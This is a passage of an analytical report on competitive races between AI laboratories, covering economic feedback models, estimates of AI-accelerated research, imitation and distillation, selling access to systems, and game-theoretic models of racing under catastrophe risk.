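Whether a speed-up is shared depends partly on whether the leader sells its best system. In *The Power Game*, the leader's profit margin depends on how much better its system is in proportion to its rival's. With a = 1, profit is 25 percent of what customers pay when the two systems are at 8 and 6 hours, but 2.5 percent when they are at 80 and 78 hours, the same two-hour gap. If a rival can learn from a system that is on sale, a leader with a narrow lead may do better to keep it for its own research. The speed-up would then be more private when the laboratories are nearly level.

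### Feedback without strategy

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models several kinds of feedback at once. The model has two competing economic blocs, which could be countries, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy makes the lead grow and the follower cannot catch up soon enough to matter.

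The model tracks a technology gap u, a deployment gap v and a hardware gap w, all on logarithmic scales. Deployment means how widely a bloc's economy uses AI. Some of Sytsma's letters already have other meanings here, so the equations below use new ones. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps move by

du/dt = λu·u + ℓ·v

dv/dt = λv·v + b·u

dw/dt = λw·w + r·y

Each λ is a gap's tendency to grow or shrink by itself. A negative λu means technology spreads to the follower, while a positive one means better AI speeds up further AI research. The coefficient ℓ measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, b measures how much use increases when technology improves, and r measures how strongly the income gap y drives investment in hardware. The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital.

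If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the leader lacks the chips and data centres to use AI as widely as it would like. Learning and income then depend on w instead of v, and a bottleneck of strength τ pushes the deployment gap back. Capital can also adjust quickly or slowly to differences in productivity, which gives four cases. The table shows when the gaps close:

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
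|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | λu + λv < 0 and λu·λv > ℓb | λv < τ, λu + λw + r < 0 and λu(λw + r) > ℓr |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same conditions, but income responds later | λv < τ, plus four conditions on technology, hardware and capital together, one of which reduces to λu(λw + r) > ℓr |

In one of Sytsma's illustrative parameter sets, each gap shrinks by itself at a rate of 0.15 per year, with ℓ = 0.2, b = 0.4 and r = 0.05. When hardware is plentiful, ℓb is 0.08, which exceeds λu·λv at 0.0225, so the lead grows even though technology spreads. When hardware is the limit and capital adjusts fast, λu(λw + r) is 0.015, which exceeds ℓr at 0.01, so the lead shrinks. If r doubles to 0.1, the lead grows instead, because the leader's income then buys hardware fast enough to loosen its hardware constraint.

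Because nobody knows the true parameters, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each lasted 20 years. The table gives percentages of runs, with fast capital first and slow capital second:

| Length of the head start | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 / 23.6 | 33.8 / 37.6 | 45.8 / 38.8 |
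| 6 months | 20.2 / 22.2 | 27.0 / 33.0 | 52.8 / 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 34.4 | 56.6 / 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 / 20.2 | 16.4 / 21.4 | 62.0 / 58.4 |

A longer head start barely changes how often a lead grows, but it makes extreme gaps more common. Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold income gap, 1,942 have a positive λu, 80 come from reinvestment in hardware, and 2 come from the loop between learning and deployment. That loop usually runs into a shortage of hardware, after which reinvestment takes over. The runs with a positive λu take about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others take longer.

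Sytsma's runs diverge 79 percent of the time, but this should not be read as a probability because most of the result follows from the range chosen for λu. Sytsma draws λu evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which makes it positive in about 62 percent of runs, and a positive λu guarantees divergence in all four cases. Of the remaining 1,500 or so runs, a little over four in ten diverge and about one in twenty reaches a 100-fold gap. These figures are more informative because they result from the feedback between technology, use and hardware, without a positive λu.

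The top of the range is also questionable. Sytsma assumes that automating research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Under these assumptions, the leader's technology grows about 0.5 log units per year faster than the follower's. But the model multiplies λu by the gap, so a λu of 0.5 produces that difference only when the leader is ahead by a factor of 2.7. At larger gaps, the leader's research advantage in the model can be much bigger than Sytsma's estimate.

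Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of restrictions on chips and hardware prevents a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases with a negative λu, but in only 12 percent of those with a positive one. Restrictions on where the leader can sell its systems are much less effective in both groups.

Neither bloc makes a strategic choice in this analysis. When capital adjusts slowly, both save the same fixed share of income, and hardware investment responds to income in a fixed way. The follower cannot give up or try harder to catch up, and the leader cannot relax or invest more to discourage the follower. In the linear-quadratic race, such reactions could decide whether a lead grew. The tests of restrictions have the same weakness, since a leader that expected chip controls would have good reason to buy hardware early.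 The equations also contain only gaps, so they don't determine how fast the frontier moves.

### How strong is the research feedback now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their model has no rival laboratories, so it bears on how fast the frontier advances and not directly on the gap between laboratories.

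The loop runs through *algorithmic efficiency*. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computing power. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find the next improvements. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

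The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both appear to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the score. So the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent, more productive.

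Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think a factor of 4 is very likely too high. A factor of 2 would give 4 percent.

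Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions (METR, 2026). METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold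 a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 9 and 15 percent can't settle the question.

The feedback matters even below the threshold. At 9 percent per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. If researchers and chips keep growing at a steady rate and the factors don't change, algorithmic progress speeds up until it settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the speed it would have without the feedback. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the current figure to be rising.

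An acceleration that crosses the threshold may still be brief. Suppose that two steps in training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. AI may also get better at improving algorithms without getting equally better at work that customers pay for. Better algorithms research would help the leader do research, but only improvement at the paid work would raise the private return.

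In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose. They are least certain about how AI capability affects algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

More direct evidence comes from the companies. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

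If Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 35 percent faster. The actual gain could be larger, because collaboration also saves time, or smaller, because people have to check the results and wait for experiments.

OpenAI's researchers are also using much more AI. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. The chart doesn't show whether research output also rose.

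AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which they reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Improving on the best existing work is harder. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve on a highly optimised version, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The easy gains were gone by then, so the test may understate what the models could do on a less optimised system.

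*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish and is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Modelling a race also requires a measurement of how much more productive the leader's research is than the follower's, which is missing too. If each index point does add 9 percent, and the follower cannot use the leader's systems, β would be about 0.09 per point of lead. But Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI heavily, which suggests that much of the speed-up is shared, and a follower that can buy the leader's latest model gets part of the rest.

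## What makes a race stall?

Laboratories may slow down on purpose for safety, but a race can also stall without either of them wanting it to. Even if both train hard whenever they are level, the race can slow down because they may rarely be level. The frontier's long-run speed is the average of its speeds at each gap, weighted by the share of time the race spends at that gap.

### A race with two states

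Suppose that capability rises in steps, which laboratories complete at random times. While two laboratories are level, each completes the next step at a rate of n0 per period. Once one gets ahead, it pauses, and the follower catches up at rate f. The frontier therefore moves only when the laboratories are level.

Let n0 be 0.5 and f be 0.25. Two level laboratories together complete steps at a rate of 1, so one of them gets ahead after 1 period on average. The follower then takes 4 periods on average to catch up. The frontier gains one step every 5 periods, which is a speed of 0.20. In general,

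speed = 1/(1/(2·n0) + 1/f) = 2·n0·f/(2·n0 + f)

If level laboratories work twice as fast, the first wait falls to half a period and the speed rises only to 0.22. If followers work twice as fast, the second wait falls to 2 periods and the speed rises to 0.33. The follower's effort matters more because the wait for the follower takes up four fifths of the race.

A leader that rests completely is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the leader keeps completing steps at rate l, and that a follower can still close the whole gap in one jump. The frontier then moves at 2·n0·(f + l)/(2·n0 + f), which is 0.40 if l is 0.25. In this version, faster catching up speeds up the frontier only if l is less than 2·n0, meaning that a leader alone progresses more slowly than two level laboratories together. That condition may not hold, because in Hörner's perpetual race effort can be high far from parity.

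The factor of 2 in 2·n0 also depends on randomness, because two tied laboratories have two independent chances of finding the next improvement. In the linear race, where nothing is random, tied laboratories reach each level of capability at the same moment, so the second laboratory's work adds nothing to the frontier. If AI laboratories mostly try the same ideas, parity is less productive than the two-state formula implies.

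### Competition can speed up a race or slow it down

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, built a theory of economic growth from races of this kind. Their economy has many industries with two firms in each. A follower has to draw level before it can take the lead, and firms choose how hard to work. In the two-state version, the effort of each level firm solves

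n0²/2 + (ρ + μ)·n0 = G/c

and the follower's own effort y solves

y²/2 + (ρ + μ + n0)·y = H/c + n0²/2

Here G is the extra income from being ahead rather than level, and H is the extra income from being level rather than behind. The discount rate ρ and the cost parameter c are as before. The imitation rate μ is now the chance per period that copying closes the whole gap, so copying removes the same share of the gap on average as in the earlier models. The follower catches up at rate f = y + μ.

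With c = 1, ρ = 0.1 and no imitation, the rates of 0.5 and 0.25 are an equilibrium if a leader earns 0.231 per period, a follower earns nothing and each level laboratory earns 0.056. In the next table, the incomes of leader and follower stay fixed while the income of level laboratories varies, with a lower income representing tougher competition at parity. The figures are this report's own calculations from the two equations.

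| Income of each level laboratory | Effort of each when level (n0) | Catch-up rate (f) | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

If two laboratories with equal capability each earned as much as a leader, neither would train at all. As competition gets tougher, level laboratories work harder to pull ahead, but a follower has less reason to catch up because drawing level would earn it so little. The frontier therefore moves fastest when competition is moderate. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues made this hump-shaped pattern well known in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005).

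In *The Power Game*, price competition leaves equally capable laboratories with no revenue from repeatable sales, which corresponds to the bottom row. A race can stall in this case even though such laboratories train harder than in any other row.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues measure competition by how easily customers switch between two products, so tougher competition also changes a leader's income. In their full model, which puts no limit on the gap, competition slows growth only when each innovation is far too large to fit American data on growth and research spending.

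### Imitation discourages effort and restarts the race

In the linear race, where investment was the same at every gap, faster imitation could only slow the frontier. In the two-state race, imitation also ends the leader's rest sooner. The next table returns to incomes of 0.231, 0.056 and 0 and varies only the imitation rate:

| Imitation rate (μ) | Effort of each when level | Average wait at parity | Average wait for the follower | Speed of the frontier |
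|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Imitation speeds up the frontier as long as it shortens the follower's wait to catch up by more than it lengthens the wait at parity. Raising the imitation rate from 0 to 0.2 shortens the follower's wait by 1.3 periods and lengthens the wait at parity by 0.4. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lengthens the wait at parity by 1.3 periods and shortens the follower's wait by only 0.7, because the follower was already catching up quickly. Copying also replaces some of the follower's own work. At an imitation rate of 0.2, the catch-up rate rises by only 0.11, because the follower cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0.16.

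Aghion and colleagues prove that a little imitation always helps in the two-state case and that progress tends to zero as imitation becomes instant. In their full model, a little imitation usually helps too, but even a little can slow growth when competition is close to perfect and innovations are not too large. Price competition between AI services that customers regard as interchangeable would be such a case, so copying may not help an AI race, despite the hump in the table.

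In another version of the model, catching up gets harder the further behind a firm is. Followers then do less research, while leaders and level firms do more because each step ahead makes a lead safer. The firms are level less often, so extra imitation is more likely to help.

If imitation has both effects, it may be best to protect some leads more than others. Acemoglu and Akcigit (2006), in *State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy*, find that full patent protection does not maximise growth. The best policy in their model protects leaders that are far ahead more than those only just ahead.

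This protection also motivates leaders with smaller leads. Suppose a large lead earns 1 per period, without further training, until a rival copies all of it. With a discount rate of 0.1 and an imitation rate of 0.1, the lead is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5. Halving the imitation rate raises that value to 6.7, so a leader with a small lead has more reason to extend it. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this a trickle-down effect.

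### When patience makes leads last

In the linear race, lower discount rates made both laboratories train harder. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) argues that lower rates can eventually slow a race. Firms discount future profits at the interest rate, so the argument applies to both cheap capital and patient owners.

Liu and colleagues' introductory example has two firms that each earn 0.5 when level. A firm one step ahead earns 1 and its rival nothing, and a firm that gets two steps ahead keeps the whole income of 1 for ever. In the solution at a discount rate of 10 percent, a leader one step ahead invests 3.75 and its follower 1.96. At 5 percent, they invest 7.59 and 3.84. Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the leader's and the follower's investment grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

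The ratio hardly changes, however, and the leader completes the next step first about two thirds of the time at either discount rate. The example shows that a leader's investment rises by more than its follower's, but it does not show a follower giving up. To show that, Liu and colleagues need their full model, in which the gap can grow without limit and no lead is assumed to be permanent.

In the full model, copying moves the follower up one step at a time, at rate κ. Both firms invest when the gap is small. The follower stops investing beyond a certain gap, and the leader stops at a larger one. A lower discount rate widens both the range of gaps in which both firms invest and the range in which only the leader does, but the leader-only range grows faster.

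As in the best-of-three contest, the cost of fighting on nearly level terms discourages the follower. Here that fight becomes longer and more expensive as firms grow more patient. The leader invests to avoid the fight by building a buffer of extra steps, and a more patient leader wants a larger buffer because it worries even about losing its lead in the distant future.

As the discount rate approaches zero, the industries spend almost all their time at gaps where the follower has given up. Leaders then take new steps only to replace those they lose to copying. The frontier's growth rate falls to κ, the rate of copying, times the size of a step. If κ is 0.04 per period, the frontier advances one step every 25 periods, however much a lead is worth.

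More patience can therefore speed up the frontier or slow it down. At high discount rates it speeds up the frontier by raising everyone's investment, but at low ones this effect is outweighed by the growing share of time spent at large gaps. In a version of the model that Liu and colleagues fit to American data, growth peaks at 1.1 percent a year when the real interest rate is around 4 percent.

The linear-quadratic race contains only part of this mechanism. Lowering the discount rate ρ from 0.1 to 0.08 reduces the curvature at which a lead starts to grow, from 0.0031 to 0.0026, so patience helps leads last. But this race cannot stall in the same way, because a stall requires the follower to stop investing and the leader to then invest less, whereas here the follower's investment falls by exactly as much as the leader's rises.

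Liu and colleagues find that at very low discount rates, neither taxing leaders' profits nor subsidising followers' research speeds up the frontier. Faster copying does, but only if it works at very large gaps, where these industries usually are, so that leaders who are far ahead still have competition to fear. This conflicts with Acemoglu and Akcigit's advice to protect the largest leads most.

### Can a distant follower catch up in one move?

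*Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?* (López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis, 2021) challenges the assumption that followers can only catch up step by step. In its model, a follower that makes a discovery closes the whole gap with some fixed probability and otherwise gains one step. The model of Liu and colleagues is the case where that probability is zero.

Even a small probability that the follower catches up with one discovery changes the result. When López-Salido and colleagues set this probability to 5 percent in the model of Liu and colleagues, the slowdown at low discount rates effectively disappears. At 25 percent, growth rises sharply as the discount rate approaches zero. The chance of catching up gives the follower a reason to keep trying however far behind it is, and its efforts force the leader to keep working.

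They estimate the probability at 28 percent by choosing the model's parameters to best reproduce American data on research spending, innovation, productivity, profit swings and markups (how far prices exceed costs). If the probability were 5 percent, 83 percent of industries in the model would have markups above 40 percent, compared with about 12 percent in the data. At the estimated probability, cutting the discount rate from 2 to 0.25 percent raises annual growth from 1.03 to 1.19 percent.

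The discouragement that Liu and colleagues describe is weaker but still present in the estimated model. When the discount rate falls by one percentage point, the higher value of future profits would by itself add 0.15 points to annual growth. Firms' reactions to each other subtract 0.06 points, and changes in the time spent at each gap add 0.01.

Liu and colleagues accept that the slowdown disappears if followers can always leapfrog. They conjecture that it remains if followers can jump several steps but no more than some fixed number, or if the chance of a complete catch-up approaches zero as the gap grows. So the dispute is about whether a very distant follower still has a real chance of catching up in one move. The 28 percent estimate is only indirect evidence about this, because it is based on the assumption that the chance is the same at every distance.

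A second criticism concerns timing. Liu and colleagues reported that after a fall in the interest rate from 4 to 2 percent, productivity growth would be higher for less than a quarter of a year before dropping below its old level. In *A Comment on "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"*, Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023) found an error in the time scale and some missing terms. The corrected model has a large productivity boom that lasts about 20 years, and the gap between leaders and followers widens much more slowly. They say these corrections leave the main theoretical results intact.

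For a race between AI laboratories, the correction matters at least as much as the theory. A model that predicts an eventual stall may first predict a long acceleration, and laboratories are unlikely to face the same costs, stakes and rules for 20 years. The 20-year figure does not apply to laboratories, because it comes from a model of the whole American economy.

### Distillation and open weights

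AI laboratories can copy each other in two ways that most firms cannot. In *distillation*, a laboratory trains its model on a better model's answers and gains some of that model's capability without repeating the research. In an *open-weight* release, a laboratory publishes the numbers its training produced, so anyone with enough chips can run the model and train it further.

These two kinds of copying work at different gaps. A follower that adopts an open-weight model rises to that model's level in one move, however far behind it was, but a follower already better than the best open model gains little. Open weights therefore limit how far anyone can fall behind, and this kind of copying prevents a stall in the model of Liu and colleagues. But adopting an open model brings a follower level with the frontier only if that model is at the frontier.

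Distillation can help a follower at any gap, as long as the follower can use the better model. It is unlikely to close the whole gap, because the follower cannot learn everything about how the leader trained its model from the model's answers, and the leader may already be training its next system. The gradual imitation in the original gap game seems to describe distillation better than a sudden jump does.

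People often describe a follower's position as a lag in time, such as six months behind. This figure does not by itself give the imitation rate. If the leader invests x1, the follower invests x2 and the gap has stopped changing, then the gap is (x1 − x2)/μ. The frontier moves at speed x1, so the follower's lag is

lag = (1 − x2/x1)/μ

A follower that only copies lags the leader by 1/μ, where μ is the imitation rate, no matter how fast the leader moves. A six-month lag then implies an imitation rate of 0.167 per month. If the follower also trains half as much as the leader, the same lag implies a rate of 0.083 per month. In the linear race with a discount rate of 1 percent per month, a unit of lead is worth nearly twice as much at the lower imitation rate as at the higher one. A short lag may therefore reflect easy copying, which discourages leaders, or hard work by the follower, which does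 not discourage them in that race.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. A follower six months behind the leader manages tasks half as long if the leader's task length doubles every six months, but only a quarter as long if it doubles every three. So followers can seem to keep pace on a chart of release dates while becoming less competitive in the market.

### When does a leader sell access to its best system?

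A leader partly controls how much its rivals can copy, because it decides who may use its systems. *The Power Game* derives a condition for selling access to a follower. One unit of the leader's output is worth e^(ag) units of the follower's own, where a is again how steeply value rises with task length. If each unit costs 1 to produce, the follower will pay at most e^(ag) for a unit of the leader's output.

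A follower that spends E at this price gets E·e^(−ag) units, which cost the leader E·e^(−ag) to produce. The leader keeps the rest as profit. But the follower also learns from what it buys, and that reduces the lead. Selling pays if

E(1 − e^(−ag)) ≥ ℓ(E)·ΔV(g)

Here ℓ(E) is how much capability the follower gains by learning, and ΔV(g) is what the leader loses for each unit of that gain. With a = 1, the profit margin is 18 percent at a gap of 0.2 and 63 percent at a gap of 1. Suppose the follower would spend 100 and its learning would cost the leader 30. At the smaller gap, the leader refuses to sell because it would earn only 18, less than the 30 it would lose. At the larger gap, it would earn 63, so it sells.

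If a small purchase is enough for the follower to learn everything it can, the leader's loss is the same however much the follower spends. The leader then sells only if the follower brings a minimum amount of business. For a loss of 30, that minimum is 166 at a gap of 0.2 and 47 at a gap of 1.

Patience makes leaders more reluctant to sell. In the linear race, a unit of lead is worth 0.4 to a leader with a discount rate of 0.1, and 0.6 to a more patient leader with a rate of 0.05. Suppose the follower spends 0.25 and learns enough to close the gap by 0.2. The less patient leader loses 0.08, so it needs a margin of 32 percent and sells once the gap reaches 0.39. The more patient leader loses 0.12 and waits until the gap reaches 0.65, when its system can complete tasks almost twice as long as the follower's system can.

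The condition assumes that the leader cannot charge for what the follower learns. If it could, a sale would be possible whenever the follower gained more from learning than the leader lost by it. In a smooth equilibrium where both laboratories follow the same rule, this is true of small amounts of learning exactly where the follower invests more than the leader, because each laboratory's investment reflects what a little progress is worth to it. Where the leader invests more, no price for the know-how alone would be acceptable to both.

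Firms may also hide an advance by not using it. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, followers can catch up only with technology the leader has put to use. Leaders sometimes shelve their newest innovation, though never when they are just one step ahead. *The Power Game*, by contrast, has leaders withhold access when they are barely ahead. The results differ because a single step in the first model can raise income a lot, while a very small gap in the second brings almost no margin.

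If leaders refuse access to their systems when the gap is small and sell it when the gap is large, followers can copy faster as the gap grows. This is the opposite of the protection that Acemoglu and Akcigit recommend, and it gives a distant follower some help when it might otherwise give up. But a leader that values a larger lead more than the revenue can stop selling, and the follower then loses this help unless another laboratory sells a system nearly as good or publishes one for free.

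## What changes if racing risks a disaster for both?

In the races described so far, a laboratory could at worst overspend or fall behind. If racing can also cause a disaster that ends both businesses, even the leader has a reason to slow down. But a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground, and the danger remains if its rival keeps going.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a safety threshold as well as the two laboratories' capabilities. Each laboratory chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, and it rises at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1.

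There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, with a hazard (a chance per unit of time) that may grow with the frontier's distance from the threshold. A pause above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until safety work catches up. Before any disaster, laboratory i earns profit at the rate

exp(α·qi − β·qj)

where qi is its own capability, qj is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Training costs nothing in this model, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to hold back. The numbers below are original calculations from the published formulas unless attributed.

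### Why a shared wish to slow down may not be enough

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and two level laboratories start at the threshold. They can race, or they can pace, which means advancing at speed v and staying safe. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β) a year, so they jointly prefer pacing if λ is larger than that. With v = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.1 a year, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year.

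Now let the hazard be 0.15 and the discount rate 0.3. If both pace, profits grow at 0.1 a year without risk, and the future is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 years of current profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year but the hazard takes away 0.15, so the future is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2), or 4 years. The table gives the payoff to the laboratory choosing the row when both commit to a speed for ever:

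| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 5 | 2 |
| Race | 10 | 4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both laboratories are better off if both pace (5 each) than if both race (4 each), but each does better by racing whatever the other does. A laboratory that paces while its rival races makes a sacrifice without becoming safer, because the rival alone pushes the frontier above the threshold.

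Pacing becomes possible when the laboratories can react to each other. A laboratory that breaks away then gets 4 instead of 10, because its rival sees the acceleration at once and races too, before any lead builds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each laboratory observes the other immediately, pacing is a Markov-perfect equilibrium if and only if the laboratories jointly prefer it.

However, racing can also be an equilibrium of the same game. If each laboratory expects the other to race whatever happens, racing earns it 4 and pacing earns it 2. The racing rules stop being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − v)α, which is 0.25 a year here. Above that level, a leader on the threshold prefers to slow down even against a rival that always races, because the growth it gives up is worth less than the danger it avoids.

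| Hazard per year | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 | No | Yes |

In the middle row, whether the laboratories risk disaster depends on what they expect of each other. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing from the threshold by as much as the rising hazard does.

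Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, to 0.04 and 0.10 when v is 0.8, because pacing then gives up less growth. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because a patient laboratory gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. In the linear race, which had no risk of disaster, patience only made both laboratories train harder.

### What a leader does while the follower catches up

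In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races and the leader decides whether to let it catch up. A leader on the safety threshold can advance at speed v while the gap closes, and then both pace. A leader above the threshold can pause until its rival or the safety work catches up. It may race a little further before pausing, or never pause.

With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, a leader on the threshold lets the follower catch up if the gap is less than about 0.9, or 11 months of work at full speed. If the gap is larger, giving up the advantage would take so long that the leader prefers to race forever, even though disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

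Level laboratories can also start too far above the threshold to pace, even when pacing is an equilibrium. They pause if safety work will catch up within about a year. If it needs longer, they race, because waiting for it would expose them to the hazard for too long.

The leader's choice between slowing down and racing can be close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. If both laboratories would pace after drawing level, slowing down would earn the leader more than racing at once.

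### Threats and taking turns

Markov rules exclude threats to race permanently after a breach. With these profits, allowing such threats doesn't make pacing easier to sustain. They sustain permanent pacing only when the laboratories jointly prefer it to racing, the same condition that Markov rules require.

Rules that depend on history can raise both laboratories' payoffs without making anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in the middle region, if the discount rate plus the hazard is below α, some equilibrium pays both laboratories more than pacing does. In it, the laboratories take long turns at risky development, each holding back while the other advances. The numbers above meet the condition, since 0.3 + 0.15 is less than 0.5. The payoffs in the earlier table may be part of the reason, since the two laboratories together get 12 when one races and the other paces, but only 10 when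 both pace. So the laboratories can cooperate without staying within the safety threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that when the laboratories start level on the threshold, low risk can force them to race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Besides low risk, this result requires the discount rate plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 1.7 a year when α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Since the hazard has to be below 0.1, the discount rate would have to exceed 160 percent a year. For more patient laboratories, the theorem does not settle whether history-dependent rules could avoid some of the racing.

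A more hopeful argument is that if one laboratory pauses, leaving its rival in control of the frontier, the rival may choose to wait for safety work because a disaster would end its profits too. Waiting would protect both laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh apply this argument repeatedly, working backwards, to find a payoff that a laboratory can secure in any equilibrium. They use that payoff to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds only if safety work moves at more than half of full speed and the discount rate exceeds α, so it doesn't apply to the example here.

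### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumed that each laboratory immediately sees the other accelerate. In the version with a fixed lag before deployment, a system stays hidden, earns nothing and creates no risk until its laboratory deploys it. A laboratory can build a lead in secret during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

With a hazard of 0.15, secretly breaking away is worth

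10 − 6·e^(−lag/10)

with the lag in years. Without a lag this is 4, the payoff when both race. As the lag grows it approaches 10, the payoff from racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 5, so it survives only if the lag is at most 1.8 years. The limit is much shorter when the hazard is just above the cutoff:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
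| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

If the hazard is 0.11 and the lag is six months, both laboratories would prefer pacing but could not sustain it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory and follow its unreleased systems could shorten the lag. Joint racing is still an equilibrium at every lag in this version, so better monitoring makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

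This analysis assumes that only deployed systems are dangerous. If unreleased systems can also cause a disaster, a laboratory that races in secret runs that risk from the start. This makes secret racing less attractive, but it also means the rival faces a danger it cannot see.

### When stopping is final

A laboratory that pauses in this game can restart whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make stopping irreversible in *Racing to Ruin*, arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. Their model has no safety threshold. The hazard comes from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both laboratories have stopped. Both keep earning from the systems they already have.

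If each laboratory sees immediately when the other stops, they advance the frontier only a limited distance. They take it at least as far as one laboratory would if its rival had never left the starting point, but no further than one would if its rival's capability stayed frozen at its current level. In one example, two laboratories share a market that grows with capability, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half for each unit of progress. The two limits are then about 1.9 and 3.5 units, so rivalry can take the frontier well beyond where a sole developer would stop.

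The upper limit depends on each laboratory knowing that its rival will see it stop and then stop too. If news of a stop arrives late, the laboratory that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Each would therefore rather stop second, and the race becomes a *war of attrition*, in which continuing harms both sides but each hopes the other will give in first.

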